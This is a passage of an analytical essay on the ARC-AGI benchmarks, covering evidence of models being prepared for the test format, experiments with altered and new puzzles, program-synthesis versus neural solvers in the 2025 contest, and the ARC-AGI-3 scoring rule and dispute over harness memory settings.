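Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to build general versions of these loops into their own products. The table fits that forecast, since Deep Think passed the best systems from outside developers in February 2026. Google has not published enough about Deep Think to show whether it uses a similar loop.

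### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge coverage

ARC's demonstration pairs provide the reliable check that a loop like Poetiq's needs. Chollet and colleagues' other condition for reliable automation is knowledge coverage, meaning training data that covers the task's domain well. Without it, they expect models to fail at problems that people could solve.

As evidence, they cite the progress on ARC-AGI-2, a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a perfect score at the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Mathematics and competitive programming have a large literature of solved problems, and an expert or a computer can check the answers. These successes show that coverage and checking are enough, but not that models need coverage. Showing that would require a domain where answers are easy to check, training data is thin, and models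 fail. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 for such a purpose, and frontier models scored below 1% on it in March 2026.

The claim is also hard to test because nobody has defined sufficient coverage. If researchers infer good coverage from a model's success and poor coverage from its failure, no result can disprove the claim. They would need to measure coverage separately, for example by counting how many training examples resemble a task, but only the companies have the data for that.

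The contrast with people also seems too strong. Chollet himself noted that people pack shapes much better in two dimensions than in three or four, so human reasoning also works better in familiar settings. The weaker claim that people need much less relevant knowledge than current models do is more plausible.

### Preparing a model for the format

ARC Prize argues that hiding the test tasks no longer stops a company from preparing its model for them, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives a recipe for doing so:

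1. Ask a model to generate new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Let it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. Repeat with the improved model.

A company could produce millions of puzzles this way. If they cover the possible ARC tasks densely enough, almost any hidden task will resemble one the model has practised, leaving it little to work out. Chollet described this danger to Patel in June 2024. Parts of this method are also common in the open competitions. Li and colleagues trained on generated puzzles in 2024, and the team that won the 2025 contest relied heavily on generated data.

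One of ARC-AGI-2's improvements may make it especially vulnerable to preparation. Its designers matched the public and hidden evaluation sets so closely that human accuracy on them differs by at most one percentage point. They wanted scores on one set to predict scores on the others. But the more closely the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, the more a model gains from practising on imitations of the public ones. ARC Prize now recommends that hidden tasks differ in kind from any public tasks.

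ARC Prize thinks the high scores reflect some real ability, because a model needs some fluid intelligence to get from the puzzles it practised to similar new ones, which older models could not do. It also believes that companies have prepared their models for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 "either incidentally or intentionally", and Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot quantify how much this has raised the scores.

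The most concrete evidence comes from ARC Prize's test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning contained the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC uses for those digits. Nothing in the digits suggests those colours, so the model must have seen ARC material in training and recognised the format from the structure of the data.

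This does not show that Google trained the model on generated puzzles. The public tasks and their colours have been online since 2019, along with hundreds of solutions and papers, so any model trained on much of the internet could know them. Exposure alone also does little to raise a score, since the base language models of March 2026 still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize published only one such passage, from one model.

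Knowing that the digits stand for colours may also help a model without giving it an unfair advantage. A model that receives the falling-cells puzzle as digits has to consider whether the rule sorts them, unless it knows they are colours. Some familiarity with the format would then only tell the model what a person can see in the picture.

OpenAI said that it had trained the o3 preview on public ARC tasks, and *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation as showing that Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on them too. ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they also generated puzzles, or how many. The companies have a reason to generate them, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025.

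Chollet's 2019 definition does not settle whether practice of this kind should count against a model. If a model trains on a million generated puzzles and then solves a hidden one, it deserves little credit if it had practised almost the same rule, but full credit if the practice had taught it a better way of looking for rules. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the puzzles and measure how much the model's performance drops.

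### Tests on altered and new puzzles

Melanie Mitchell, who had wanted to see o3 solve variations of the ARC tasks, works with a group at the Santa Fe Institute that has run several tests of this kind. The simplest is in Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. The puzzles were otherwise identical. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version at its medium setting:

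| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the digits those tasks normally use, though they call the experiment preliminary.

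Training on ARC is one possible cause of the loss. Language models have also been trained on far more tables and arrays of digits than grids of punctuation marks, so a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle might do worse with symbols too. Symbols may also merge into tokens differently, which earlier work on ARC found to matter. Repeating the experiment on grid puzzles unrelated to ARC would be more informative. If the loss there were just as large, preparation for ARC could not be the reason. GPT-5.2 kept most of its ability after the change, so memory of the format explains at most part of its score.

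The main experiment in that study examined the rules behind correct answers on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple tasks built around concepts such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give both the output grid and the rule for producing it, then judged by hand whether the rule was the one the task designers intended. o3 solved 75.6% of the tasks when it had a tool for running code, and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

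In one task, for example, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but failed on the test grid, as sorting does in the falling-cells puzzle.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. People saw pictures while the models received digits, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. When the models received pictures, the pattern reversed, and o3's score understated what it had understood. Even with the code tool, it solved only 29% of the tasks, but it stated the intended rule for 40%.

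This experiment is also better evidence that models use unintended rules than that they were prepared for the test. A model with heavy practice on ARC should have learned that the order of the colour numbers never matters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. Gemini 3, which treated the digits as colours, might avoid the mistake. The results therefore support Mitchell's doubts about what the 2025 models had learned, but they do not show that anyone had trained them for the test.

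The group's newest study, *PotARCin*, comes closest to testing both. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles by hand and compared models' scores on them with their scores on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They also tested whether a model could use a rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether five new pairs follow it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three commercial models scored as follows:

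| Model | Training tasks: output grid | Training tasks: all five tests | New puzzles: output grid | New puzzles: all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |

The models are within five points of each other on the training tasks but 33 points apart on the new puzzles. One would expect this if practice had raised all three to a similar level on familiar tasks and they differed in how well they handled new ones.

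One would also expect this if the new puzzles were simply harder, since an easy test hides differences between strong models. The researchers estimate that their puzzles lie between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but they did not measure this. They kept a puzzle if at least one colleague, usually out of two or three, could solve it, and they ran no study with outside participants. They also ran the models at low effort to save money. Claude, which did best, used about twice as many tokens on the new puzzles as the other two models. The 31% to 64% may therefore reflect effort as much as novelty.

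The five extra tests raise a similar problem. A model that passes each test 80% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 33% of the time, and nobody has measured how often a person would. The researchers allowed for this and found that the models passed all five more often than they would have if the results were independent. They also examined cases where a model had written a correct program but failed another test. On the training tasks, only about 21% of those wrong answers matched the output of the model's own program, so in most cases the model was not consistently applying a rule it had stated correctly.

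The researchers see this as a sign of shallow understanding. But each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to discover the rule again every time and may have found it once and missed it the next time. GPT-5.4's results did vary between runs. It passed all five tests on 185 training tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were the same. A person who had worked out a rule would remember it for the next question. Asking all five questions in one conversation could distinguish unreliable discovery from poor understanding.

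## Whether explicit program search beats trained networks

The companies with the highest ARC-AGI-2 scores publish little about their methods and can spend as much as they like, so their results are weak evidence about Chollet's remedy, program synthesis. The ARC competitions allow a fairer comparison, because all entries run offline on the same modest hardware and teams that want a prize have to publish their code. Several researchers have also built small solvers, some of which search for programs in code while others train a network.

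### The 2025 competition

In 2025, 1,455 teams competed on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won with 24.03% on the 120 private tasks. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024, came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. Nobody else reached 7%. All three leading teams relied on trained neural networks, and none depended on searching for explicit programs during the contest. Guillermo Barbadillo, whose write-up explores combining search with learning, came fifth with 6.53%.

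By NVIDIA's account, methods that need a large model to reason at length or use tools could not finish within the contest's time limit. The team therefore did the slow work beforehand, using increasingly strong open models to generate puzzles in stages and training smaller models on the results. During the contest, these smaller models only had to adapt their weights to each puzzle's examples through test-time training. ARC Prize adds that NVARC combined them with components from the Tiny Recursive Model, described below.

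The contest run cost $0.20 per task, excluding the cost of generating the puzzles and training on them. NVARC's win favours networks if the comparison covers only the solving stage, but the models had already trained on many imitation puzzles. Chollet had objected to this kind of preparation in 2024.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, did without language models. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) learns from the public ARC tasks and from ConceptARC, with 1,000 recoloured, rotated, flipped or shifted versions of each puzzle. It is a single network with two layers, which improves an answer over and over. In the pseudocode, x is the input, y the current answer, and z a list of numbers that holds intermediate working:

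```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = network(x, y, z)
        y = network(y, z)
```

A full run uses the same small network 336 times. During training, the procedure compares the current answer, y, with the correct grid after each of the 16 rounds and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has. Reusing the network gives it the depth of a very large one without the extra weights, which would make it easier to memorise the few available examples. In tests on Sudoku puzzles, using four layers with fewer repetitions lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that memorisation caused the drop but has no theory to support this.

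TRM scored 44.6% on the public evaluation set for ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the one for ARC-AGI-2. An older and larger model of the same type, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), had scored 40.3% and 5.0% on those sets. In ARC Prize's tests on the semi-private tasks, HRM scored only 32% and 2%, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. TRM's public scores may overstate its ability in the same way.

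TRM has about 7 million parameters, but this figure is somewhat misleading because TRM also learns a separate list of numbers for every version of every puzzle. These lists add more than 100 million weights, according to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by the independent researcher mvakde. The settings in Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper imply about 490 million (960 puzzles, 1,000 versions of each, and 512 numbers per version). Much of what TRM learns about a particular rule may be stored in these lists, and TRM has to train on a new puzzle before it can solve it.

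This makes the contest's time limit a problem. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, calculates that TRM's original training took about 750,000 steps, while the contest allows about 15,000 with batches half the size, which is 1% of the training examples. McGovern therefore trained the model on public tasks beforehand and only fine-tuned it during the contest.

It is also unclear how much the repetition matters. An ordinary transformer that the blogger mvakde trained from scratch, without any repetition, scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Training and running it took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and cost 67 cents. TRM took about three days on four much more expensive chips. The figures for the ordinary transformer are mvakde's own, but the code is public.

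The blogger also tested changed versions of the model. The ARC-AGI-1 score fell from 44% to 24% without the separate list of numbers for each puzzle. It fell by the same amount when the model received each cell's position as a place in one long line, as in ordinary text, instead of in three dimensions. When the model trained on each puzzle separately, it scored 20%, so more than half of its score came from training on many puzzles together.

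Other networks trained only on ARC-style data did as well or better. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu et al., 2026) reports that a network treating the grids as pictures scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about as much as the average online worker. *arc tiny transformer models*, a collection of small open models, reports that one with 50 million parameters scored 9% on the public set with its weights frozen and 47.75% with test-time training and a vote over altered versions of each puzzle. A frozen model almost nine times as large scored 9.25%. The higher-scoring networks all learn from each puzzle before solving it, which seems to matter more than their size or exact design.

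### CompressARC on one puzzle

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a solver that uses almost no outside data. It starts each puzzle with a new network of 76,000 random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone.

It relies on a principle from information theory, that the shortest complete description of some data is usually the best explanation. For the falling-cells puzzle, one could describe the grids by listing the colour of every cell, along with an invented answer. It is shorter to list only the inputs and add the rule, and the rule then supplies the answer. Nobody can compute the shortest description in general, which was Gurevich's objection to Chollet's formula. Liao and Gu avoid the problem by allowing only descriptions of one form. A network turns a block of numbers, z, into all the puzzle's grids, and a list of corrections fixes its mistakes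 on the known ones. Training minimises the approximate length of this description:

```
L = KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) + cross-entropy
```

The first term, a KL divergence, is the information in z. The solver draws each number in z from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, at a cost of

```
½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)
```

The first term is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, because the number is then pure noise. A number close to 3 with a spread of 0.1 adds 6.3 nats, or about 9 bits. The second term is the length of the corrections. A cell adds about 0.01 bits if the network gives the right colour a probability of 99%, and 3.3 bits if it gives all ten colours equal probability. The missing output adds nothing, so the network can fill it in any way. The formula leaves out the network's weights, so it only approximates the length of a real program.

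Liao and Gu traced the solver on a puzzle they call "Color the Boxes". Light-blue lines divide each input grid into boxes, and the output colours them. Boxes in the corners stay black and the middle one becomes magenta. The others become red at the top, blue at the bottom, yellow on the left and green on the right. The network's attempts at the missing output changed as follows:

| Training step | Attempt at the missing output |
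|---|---|
| 50 | The light-blue lines are in the right places, and the other cells have no clear colours |
| 150 | Neighbouring cells have similar colours |
| 200 | Blobs of colour stop at the lines, and the corners are black |
| 350 | The side boxes have the right colours but untidy edges, and the middle has a tinge of magenta |
| 1,500 | The answer is complete, apart from occasional mistakes that the solver filters out |

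Only 4 of the 18 arrays of numbers in z still contained information at the end of training. These included the positions of the light-blue lines in each grid and a table matching the four directions with four colours, which a programmer might well store too. In some repeat runs one of these arrays also dropped to zero, and the solver then typically failed, so Liao and Gu call the run they show a lucky one.

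CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the easier training tasks, at about 20 minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize reports a score of about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Under the same restriction, a standard image network solved 0.75%, so the design of CompressARC's network clearly matters. Liao and Gu built it to treat a recoloured, rotated or flipped puzzle like the original, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the public training tasks to improve this design. So although the solver has no pretraining, it has prior knowledge, which would count in Chollet's formula.

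### Searching for programs in code

Researchers have also continued to build systems that write explicit programs. The closest to Chollet's 2024 proposal is SOAR, which Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer describe in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025). It alternates between two stages:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs for each puzzle, runs them on the examples and revises them.
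2. The researchers retrain the model on the record of these searches, so that its guesses in the next round are better.

Even a failed program can be a useful training example, because it correctly solves a different puzzle, one with the outputs it produced. SOAR needs neither a hand-written programming language nor a collection of existing solutions. According to ARC Prize's announcement, SOAR scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers used the 400 public evaluation tasks. The later report by Chollet and colleagues describes 52% as the size of the improvement, probably by mistake, since the rest of the passage closely follows the announcement.

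Jeremy Berman's later work suggests that the programs need not be in code. He used Python in 2024, but in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* he has xAI's Grok 4 write instructions in English. The model writes 30 sets of instructions, revises the best five separately, and then combines the five best into five new ones, for at most 40 attempts per task. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists a custom solver built on Grok 4, apparently Berman's, at 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 16.0% for Grok 4 alone. English can express vague rules that are awkward to program, but a model has to carry them out. The solver used a commercial model and far more compute than the contest allows.

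The strongest evidence for code comes from AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) applies the same principle as CompressARC to ordinary programs. An evolutionary search looks for the programs that describe the examples most briefly, counting both the length of the program and its errors. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search.

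The search keeps a range of plausible programs, not just the best one. On a puzzle where cells fall, for example, the two guesses the contest allows could then cover both the right rule and a sorting rule.

Case and Danger report that AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, equivalent to 16 of 120 tasks. It used 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, which costs $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of NVARC's cost. They compare this score with those of the top three teams in 2025, but those teams were scored on the private set. The standard error with 120 tasks is about three points. Still, 13% without a neural network is surprisingly good, because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve.

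Case and Danger's combination of AlexNot and NVARC's solver scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. NVARC's 24.03% was on the private tasks, so AlexNot may not account for the whole difference. If NVARC's solver and AlexNot succeeded independently, at 24.03% and 13.33%, at least one of them would solve 34% of the tasks. The combined score is not far below that, which suggests that the two often solve different puzzles. Li and colleagues had found that program writing and direct prediction also often solve different puzzles on ARC-AGI-1.

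### Code, networks or both

| System | What it learns or starts from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Generated puzzles, then each test puzzle | – | 24.03% private | $0.20 per task, plus earlier training |
| TRM | Public puzzles | 44.6% public | 7.8% public | Four high-end chips for about three days |
| mvakde's transformer | Public puzzles | 44% public | 7% public | 67 cents in total |
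| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time, with a hand-designed network | 20% public | About 4% | 20 minutes per task |
| SOAR | A language model and its own program searches | Up to 52% public | – | – |
| AlexNot | Hand-written detectors | – | 13.33% public | $0.000035 per task |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both of the above | – | 31.53% semi-private | – |

Trained networks did better than program search in the 2025 contest, where entries had equal budgets. NVARC scored more than three times as much as any entry outside the top three, and program search no longer led as it had in 2020. The research systems are harder to compare because their budgets and training data differ. On ARC-AGI-1, SOAR scored 52%, within the 44% to 60% range of the better small networks, so writing code was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

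AlexNot is a good reason not to dismiss code. It beat TRM on the same public ARC-AGI-2 set at a tiny fraction of the cost, and adding it to a strong network seems to help. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence for combining code with neural networks, not for returning to systems without them, and the results so far support that view.

Chollet and colleagues define program synthesis broadly enough to include TRM, CompressARC and test-time training, so by their definition every system in the table is a success for it. The narrower idea that solving new puzzles requires a search through explicit programs did badly in the 2025 contest. But the idea that a solver must build something new for each puzzle has held up well. The 50-million-parameter model scored 9% when frozen and more than five times that once it could adapt.

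### Dollars and data

Researchers who build these systems use "efficiency" in at least two senses. ARC Prize plots scores against cost per task, and its *Leaderboard* calls this relationship a key measure of efficiency. Chollet's 2019 definition instead counts only knowledge and experience.

AlexNot spent far less per solved task than NVARC or Gemini 3 Pro, at about a fortieth of a cent on the public set. NVARC spent about 83 cents per solved task on the private set. Gemini 3 Pro spent about $2.60 per solved task on the semi-private set, or about $57 inside Poetiq's refinement loop. These averages favor low-scoring systems, because the tasks they solve tend to be the easy ones. Running AlexNot longer could not add another 70 points to its score unless its programs can express the remaining rules.

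Cost per task also leaves out whatever a developer spent before the test. The blogger mvakde complains that the leaderboard omits the enormous cost of pretraining a commercial model, and that dividing a total by the number of tasks makes little sense for models such as TRM, which train on all the test puzzles at once. A company could spend any amount on preparation and still appear very efficient. The same objection applies, on a smaller scale, to NVARC's $0.20.

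By Chollet's definition, the ranking looks different. NVARC scored highest among the individual systems on ARC-AGI-2 but used the most training data. TRM used far fewer puzzles and scored 7.8%, and CompressARC used only the test puzzle and scored about 4%. AlexNot does not fit this pattern, but its developers supplied knowledge by hand, and nobody has measured how much. The comparison suggests that, for small networks, much of the improvement on ARC came from more training data rather than better learning.

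Researchers can measure this more directly by fixing the training data and comparing scores. The blogger's experiment is a small example. The same transformer scored 20% when it learned from each puzzle alone and 44% when it could also learn from the others. The higher score does not show that the model learns inefficiently, since people also use experience from other puzzles and a good learner should benefit from it. But TRM needed a thousand altered copies of each puzzle, so it still learns less efficiently than a person who needs three examples. To make such differences visible, mvakde wants ARC Prize to ban generated puzzles on the first two benchmarks and use those benchmarks to test how much a system can learn from little data.

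### The 2026 competition and Ndea

ARC Prize will accept entries to its 2026 contest until 2 November and plans to announce the results on 4 December. Until then the leaderboard shows semi-private scores, including 31.53% for AlexNot with NVARC, but the private set will decide the winners. ARC Prize offers a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible entry to reach 85%. Commercial models have already passed 85% on the semi-private tasks, so the contest now mainly tests whether an open system can reach that score on a small budget.

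Chollet and Knoop have also founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue their own approach. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports that Chollet started it after leaving Google. According to Turing Post, Ndea plans to combine deep learning and program synthesis, as Chollet had already outlined to Patel. Ndea does not appear to have published any research results by October 2026, so the evidence on Chollet's remedy still comes from other people's systems.

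## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory settings

Unlike ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which give the solver everything it needs at the start, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to try the controls to find out what they do and what counts as winning. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard test and 99.9% in a version with better memory between moves. People disagree about which score reflects the model's ability.

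### Games without instructions

According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, and finishing one opens the next.

Suppose the falling-cells puzzle were a game of this kind. The player sees some coloured cells and a grey outline near the bottom of the grid. One key makes the cells in the leftmost column drop, and another switches to the next column. The player learns only when the level ends that the aim is to fill the outline. In the second level, red cells don't fall. In the third, clicking on a red cell turns it blue, and then it falls. The last level requires the player to use all these rules together.

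The paper lists four abilities that such games require: exploring to get information, using it to model how the game works, working out the goal, and planning moves to reach it. The earlier benchmarks mainly tested modelling, because their examples supplied the information and the goal was always to produce the right grid.

The games rely on the same kind of core knowledge as the puzzles, including the idea that some objects act on purpose. They contain no letters, digits, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". Each has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. Later levels are meant to be hard because they combine what the player has learned, not because they are bigger or more obscure.

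ARC Prize also wanted each game to be unlike existing video games and unlike the other games in the set. In its practical check, two games were too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. Taken literally, this is a weak check. A program that solves both games has to be about as long as the longer of the two separate programs, so it can save half the length only if the games need nearly the same program, and two games could share most of their rules and still pass.

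ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The public games are a demonstration, and their rules overlap only a little with those of the hidden games. ARC Prize limited the overlap because it believed that companies had trained their models for the older benchmarks on puzzles like the public ones.

### How people did

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people per game. It kept a game only if at least two of its players finished it. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark is true because the organisers kept only what some people had solved.

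ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports human results for each public game. Each game has a meaningless four-character name, to avoid hinting at its rules. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Over all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% under the benchmark's scoring rule. These records don't fit The Algorithmic Bridge's claim that humans reliably score above 90%.

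### The scoring rule

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, and compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning, running code and other internal steps are free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule as follows, where h is the human baseline for a level, a is the AI's number of actions and l is the number of the level:

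```
level score = (h / a)²,  but at most 1.15
game score  = Σ (l × level score) / Σ l
total score = average of the game scores
```

Unfinished levels score zero. A game score also can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to the finished levels.

Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | (h / a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
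| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 60 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weighted sum is 1.15 + 2.30 + 3.00 + 2.56 + 1.25 = 10.26. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 68.4%. If the AI had never finished the fifth level, it would have scored 60.1%. If, without finishing the fifth level, it had been as fast on the third and fourth levels as on the first two, the weighted sum would have given 76.7%, but the score for finishing four of five levels is capped at 10/15, or 66.7%.

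The paper's formula differs from this rule because it caps the ratio h / a at 1.15 before squaring it. This allows a level score of up to 132% and gives the invented game 71.9%. The formula is probably a mistake, since the paper's text limits level scores to 115%. The difference doesn't affect weak models, which rarely beat the baseline, and hardly affects nearly perfect ones, since a game score can't exceed 100%.

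The original rule capped level scores at 100%, so an AI had to match or beat the baseline on every level to score 100% overall. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% this way, but with a cap of 115%, an AI could take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last of five levels and still reach 100% by using fewer actions than the baseline on the other four.

ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level by ranking the people who completed it and taking the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. Only two people finished bp35, so the slower of them is the baseline for its last level, even though a typical tester never got that far. Until April 2026, ARC Prize compared AIs with the second-best player. It changed this because in at least one game an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions, however well they played afterwards.

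### From 0.5% to 62.7%

These are scores on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard conditions:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

At release, Google's best model scored 0.40% under the revised scoring, OpenAI's 0.20% and xAI's 0.10%. The Decoder's launch report gave 0.37% as the best score. An AI that finished only the tutorial of every six-level game, as fast as the baseline, would score 1/21, or 4.8%. So the March models mostly failed even the tutorials, or needed far more actions than people did.

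The Algorithmic Bridge called Sol's 7.8% scandalously bad because it was poor by human standards, and scandalously good because it was about 20 times GPT-5.5's score. It also extrapolated that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, while OpenAI looked for a fault in the test.

### What the model could remember

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. By OpenAI's account, each turn in ARC Prize's harness went like this:

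1. The harness sent the model a short prompt, the earlier frames and the model's own earlier replies.
2. The model reasoned privately and then wrote a visible reply that ended with an action.
3. The harness carried out the action, added the reply and the new frame to the history, and discarded the private reasoning.
4. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

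A reasoning model does most of its thinking in private. In the game with the falling cells, it might work out that red cells don't fall but reply only with the name of a key. On the next turn, it would see the frame and the key but not the discovery. The prompt stated that the model's entire reply would carry over, but not that its private reasoning would disappear.

The 175,000-character limit on the history was also tight. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of vc33, a public game, so a model could lose the beginning of a level while still playing it.

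OpenAI's researchers changed two settings, both of which the company uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

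OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and anyone can test it because the public games are open. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether Sol mainly needed its old thoughts or its old observations. The experiment also used only public games. In the same harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This fits the paper's statement that the public games are easier, but ARC Prize describes them as harder in its testing policy.

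### ARC Prize's case for a plain interface

ARC Prize had argued from the start against helping the model with software. Its official leaderboard is meant to show how a model handles problems nobody prepared it for, just as people arrive at the testing centre without knowing what to expect. If developers build strategies for the games into a harness, the score partly measures the developers' work. As an extreme example, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

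Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models can read the frames well enough, and that engineered harnesses don't carry over from games their makers have seen to games they haven't.

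The result for tr87 supports the claim about reading the frames. The claim about carrying over to other games is weaker, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games that the researchers worked on. The Decoder described the 97.1% on tr87 as a score on a known game, but going by the paper's list, the game seems to have been unfamiliar. The failure on bp35 may only show that bp35 is hard, since 2 of 14 people finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

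The Duke harness was also largely a memory aid. Its main feature lets the model run Python code to look up parts of its action history. The big gain on tr87 therefore fits OpenAI's diagnosis, though it came several months earlier and from a different company's model.

OpenAI's settings weren't specific to the games, and the paper had expected general ideas like these to move from harnesses into the models' own interfaces, as chain-of-thought prompting had done. The Decoder agreed with OpenAI that a benchmark score always depends partly on the technical set-up, but noted that the official scores leave out provider-specific settings. ARC Prize uses a single set-up for all companies so that models can be compared fairly.

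A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago, which is a reason to let models keep their earlier reasoning too. The standard harness doesn't prevent a model from remembering, though. The model can write its discoveries into its reply, and a very capable model should work out that it needs to. ARC Prize holds that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That seems right as a requirement for general AI, but a model that fails it may be bad at taking notes rather than at learning.

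### Astra under both harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had accepted that there were two questions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a Standard harness, which is the same for every company and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write, and for a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a company designed for its model. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the 55 semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort:

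| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
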